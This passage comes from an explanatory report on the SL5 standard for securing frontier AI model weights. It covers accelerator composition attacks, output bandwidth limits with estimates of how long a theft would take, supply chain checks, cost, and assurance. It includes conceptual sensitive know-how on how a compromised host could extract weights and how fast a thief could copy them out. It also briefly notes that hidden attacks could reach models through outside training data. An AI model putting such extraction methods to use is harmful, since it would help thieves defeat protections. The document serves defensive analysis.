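Because the host still chooses which operations to run, an attacker who compromises it could steal data through a composition attack, which combines operations that are each authorised but together reveal a secret. Suppose a model's first operation multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights and its last operation returns the answer, with many other calculations normally in between. If a compromised host could skip those calculations and send in a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, the answer would be one column of the weights. A signature check wouldn't stop this, because both operations are genuine.

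Task-sequence attestation prevents this by also checking the order of operations. The accelerator's firmware has the approved sequence and rejects any operation that is out of order. In the example, the host couldn't go straight from the first operation to the last.

As an alternative, the standard suggests fusing many operations into a single GPU kernel and verifying that neither this kernel nor any permitted combination of kernels leaks data. A company could do this without the chipmaker's help, but the software would be more complicated.

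Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either method would work for training, fine-tuning and research on models' internal workings. Serving a finished model is probably the easiest case, since it repeats much the same steps for every request. Researchers who study a model's internals want to see the intermediate results, which a fixed sequence is designed to hide.

### Links between sites

The isolated network may cover several buildings or cities. Each connection between sites must pass through two encryption devices in a row, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. Both devices need validation at Level 3 or above of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption equipment. Traffic from a Weight Enclave must also travel in hardened, alarmed conduit once it leaves the secure area, even though it is encrypted.

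Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and enclaves at different sites can't connect directly. If a company needs to move more data out of an enclave than its limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted disks. This could rule out training one model across several data centres, as some companies now do. The standard mentions a speculative workaround in which couriers would bring the sites' results together once a day. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could be made safe enough to relax the rule.

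### How long would it take to steal the weights?

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. Attackers who have taken over every computer inside still can't send data out any faster. The minimum time for a theft is

time = size of the weights in bits / speed limit in bits per second

The standard sets no figure for the limit, so this example uses assumed numbers. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If the company runs 10,000 AI agents in the enclave, each sending out 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the legitimate traffic is 16 million bits per second. If the limit were set at that rate, a thief who used all of it would need a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to copy out the weights.

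That is too fast to be safe, but the company can reduce what it sends. The standard suggests removing a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. If reasoning makes up 90% of the tokens, the limit can drop to 1.6 million bits per second. The last column below is for a thief who first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, which would probably make the stolen model somewhat worse.

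| Speed limit | Full weights (2 TB) | Compressed weights (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 16 megabits per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 1.6 megabits per second | 116 days | 29 days |
| 0.16 megabits per second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months |

A thief who used the whole connection would block the company's own traffic, which someone should notice. If the thief used only a tenth of it, the theft would take ten times as long.

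The limit works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs. If a company ran 100,000 agents instead of 10,000, it would need ten times the bandwidth, and a thief could steal the weights in a tenth of the time. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. By this calculation, both could be right, depending on how much a company has to send out.

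Small secrets need other protection, because an important research method may be a few lines of code, which would pass through any of these limits in less than a second. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that a person can memorise an idea but not terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues say in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company might have to restrict its staff's travel, communication and remote work to protect ideas from the most capable states.

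### Checking the hardware supply

An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can get around every other control. The standard therefore requires chipmakers to guard against tampering from design onwards. Buyers must keep a list of their suppliers, assess them continuously and make them pass the same requirements on to their own suppliers. Buyers must also inspect critical components before first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

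Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the company tests a sample. It checks that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would expose a faulty design, which affects every chip, but could easily miss a few altered chips. If someone had tampered with 10 chips in a batch of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time.

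The standard's supply chain controls are less developed than its accelerator controls. Six of the nine mostly refer readers to existing NIST guidance, SP 800-161. The standard also calls for several suppliers "where feasible", but this may not be feasible for accelerators.

### Cost and lost research speed

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the levels, estimates that full-scale level 5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he argues that companies won't pay for them, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind rivals who spent less. He proposes that the US government fund and own the facilities, starting with small prototypes that run finished models but don't train new ones.

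Nevo answers the worry about speed by saying that developing the tools doesn't oblige anyone to use them yet. That is true of research and prototypes, but it doesn't address what happens when a company turns the protection on and its researchers lose interactive access to the most valuable models.

The task force has tried to keep that loss small. In the talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* (2025), Thiergart, the standard's lead author, accepted several of the industry's objections. She said that government clearances take too long, extreme secrecy between teams would reduce productivity too much, and engineers won't move to a data centre in the desert. The standard therefore lets staff work from secure offices in cities, allows quick experiments outside the enclaves, and replaces government clearances with five levels of private vetting.

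The cost could be prohibitive for smaller companies. In a separate report on governance, RAND warns that overly strict security rules could limit innovation and keep small firms out. The standard partly avoids this problem because it applies only to models that a company decides need level 5, but a law based on it might not.

### Can anyone reach level 5?

In 2024, RAND wrote that level 5 was not yet possible. Its experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the level 3 benchmark was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

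By August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gave a more optimistic assessment. It describes a level 5 facility that companies could build today with proven technology, including data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. But the facility only runs finished models, with fixed software and limited connections. That might suit a government that needs a trustworthy model in an emergency, though it wouldn't suit a company using AI to develop the next model, which is the main use the SL5 standard is meant for.

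Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that outside data may contain hidden attacks on the models that learn from it, and that no current method reliably detects them. The standard therefore requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, and to fund better detection. It is also uncertain whether suitable accelerators will be ready in time.

Even if the task force succeeds, the protection could also arrive after the models that need it, since the standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, the task force's parent organisation, considers this likely unless something changes (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). Thiergart replied in her talk that partial progress still makes attacks much more expensive.

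### What only a government can provide

A private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting system the strongest feasible private approximation, and say companies may need government help to make it adequate. Some of the best encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors, as is the US programme that approves trusted chip factories.

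Nevo would involve the government much more deeply, with intelligence agencies sharing what they know about threats and testing companies' defences. This seems unavoidable at level 5, since much of what is known about such attackers is secret. It would also give one government considerable influence over how private companies run their most important systems, which may worry foreign customers and staff.

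### Comparison with level 3

RAND doesn't appear to have published a separate standard for level 3, but its 2024 benchmark gives enough detail for a comparison.

| | RAND's level 3 benchmark | SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Allowed | None |
| Access to weights | Through software that makes copying difficult | Only by signed code inside an isolated enclave |
| Limit on outputs | Number of requests per user account | Hardware limit on all data leaving the enclave |
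| Accelerators | Careful choice of suppliers | Self-protecting chips that don't trust the host |
| Staff | Insider threat programme | Five levels of vetting, and two people present in secure areas at all times |

A company could meet most of the level 3 benchmark with products it can buy now. The main work is reducing the number of people and programs that can access the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

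Leading companies seem to be at roughly level 3. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. A later essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at about level 3, but also cites a reported breach in April 2026 in which outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Level 3 should prevent such misuse of insider access, although using a model isn't the same as stealing its weights. Both estimates come from outsiders, and neither is based on an audit.

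### Evidence that a site meets a level

A company's statement that it follows RAND's levels proves little about its security. RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its concrete measures. Outsiders can't check such a commitment because it doesn't specify what the company must have in place.

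Attempts to break in would provide useful evidence. For level 3, RAND's benchmark calls for testing by an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to act as an insider. Level 4 adds repeated automated and manual attempts to extract weights. The SL5 standard keeps NIST's requirement for such tests but lets each company choose how often to run them.

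Ordinary security firms can't imitate a level 5 attacker. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises led by US intelligence and military agencies, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. The site would clearly have failed if the testers got the weights out, but an unsuccessful attempt would be evidence of security only if the testers had the time, money and secret knowledge of a real top-priority operation.

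Tests go out of date as the system changes, so a site also needs continuous evidence. The standard requires constant checks of the accelerators' attestation reports, with logs that reveal tampering. These checks would show that approved software was still running, but not that it was free of flaws.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists to rank the most important work in AI security. Confidential computing came fourth, methods for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security audits.

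For now, the SL5 standard lets a company's own chief security officer accredit its secure buildings. Whether this gives meaningful assurance is an open question, according to Thiergart and colleagues. A company under pressure to release its next model has a strong incentive to approve its own buildings. A customer or government that relies on an SL5 claim should therefore ask who outside the company tested the site and what they were allowed to try.
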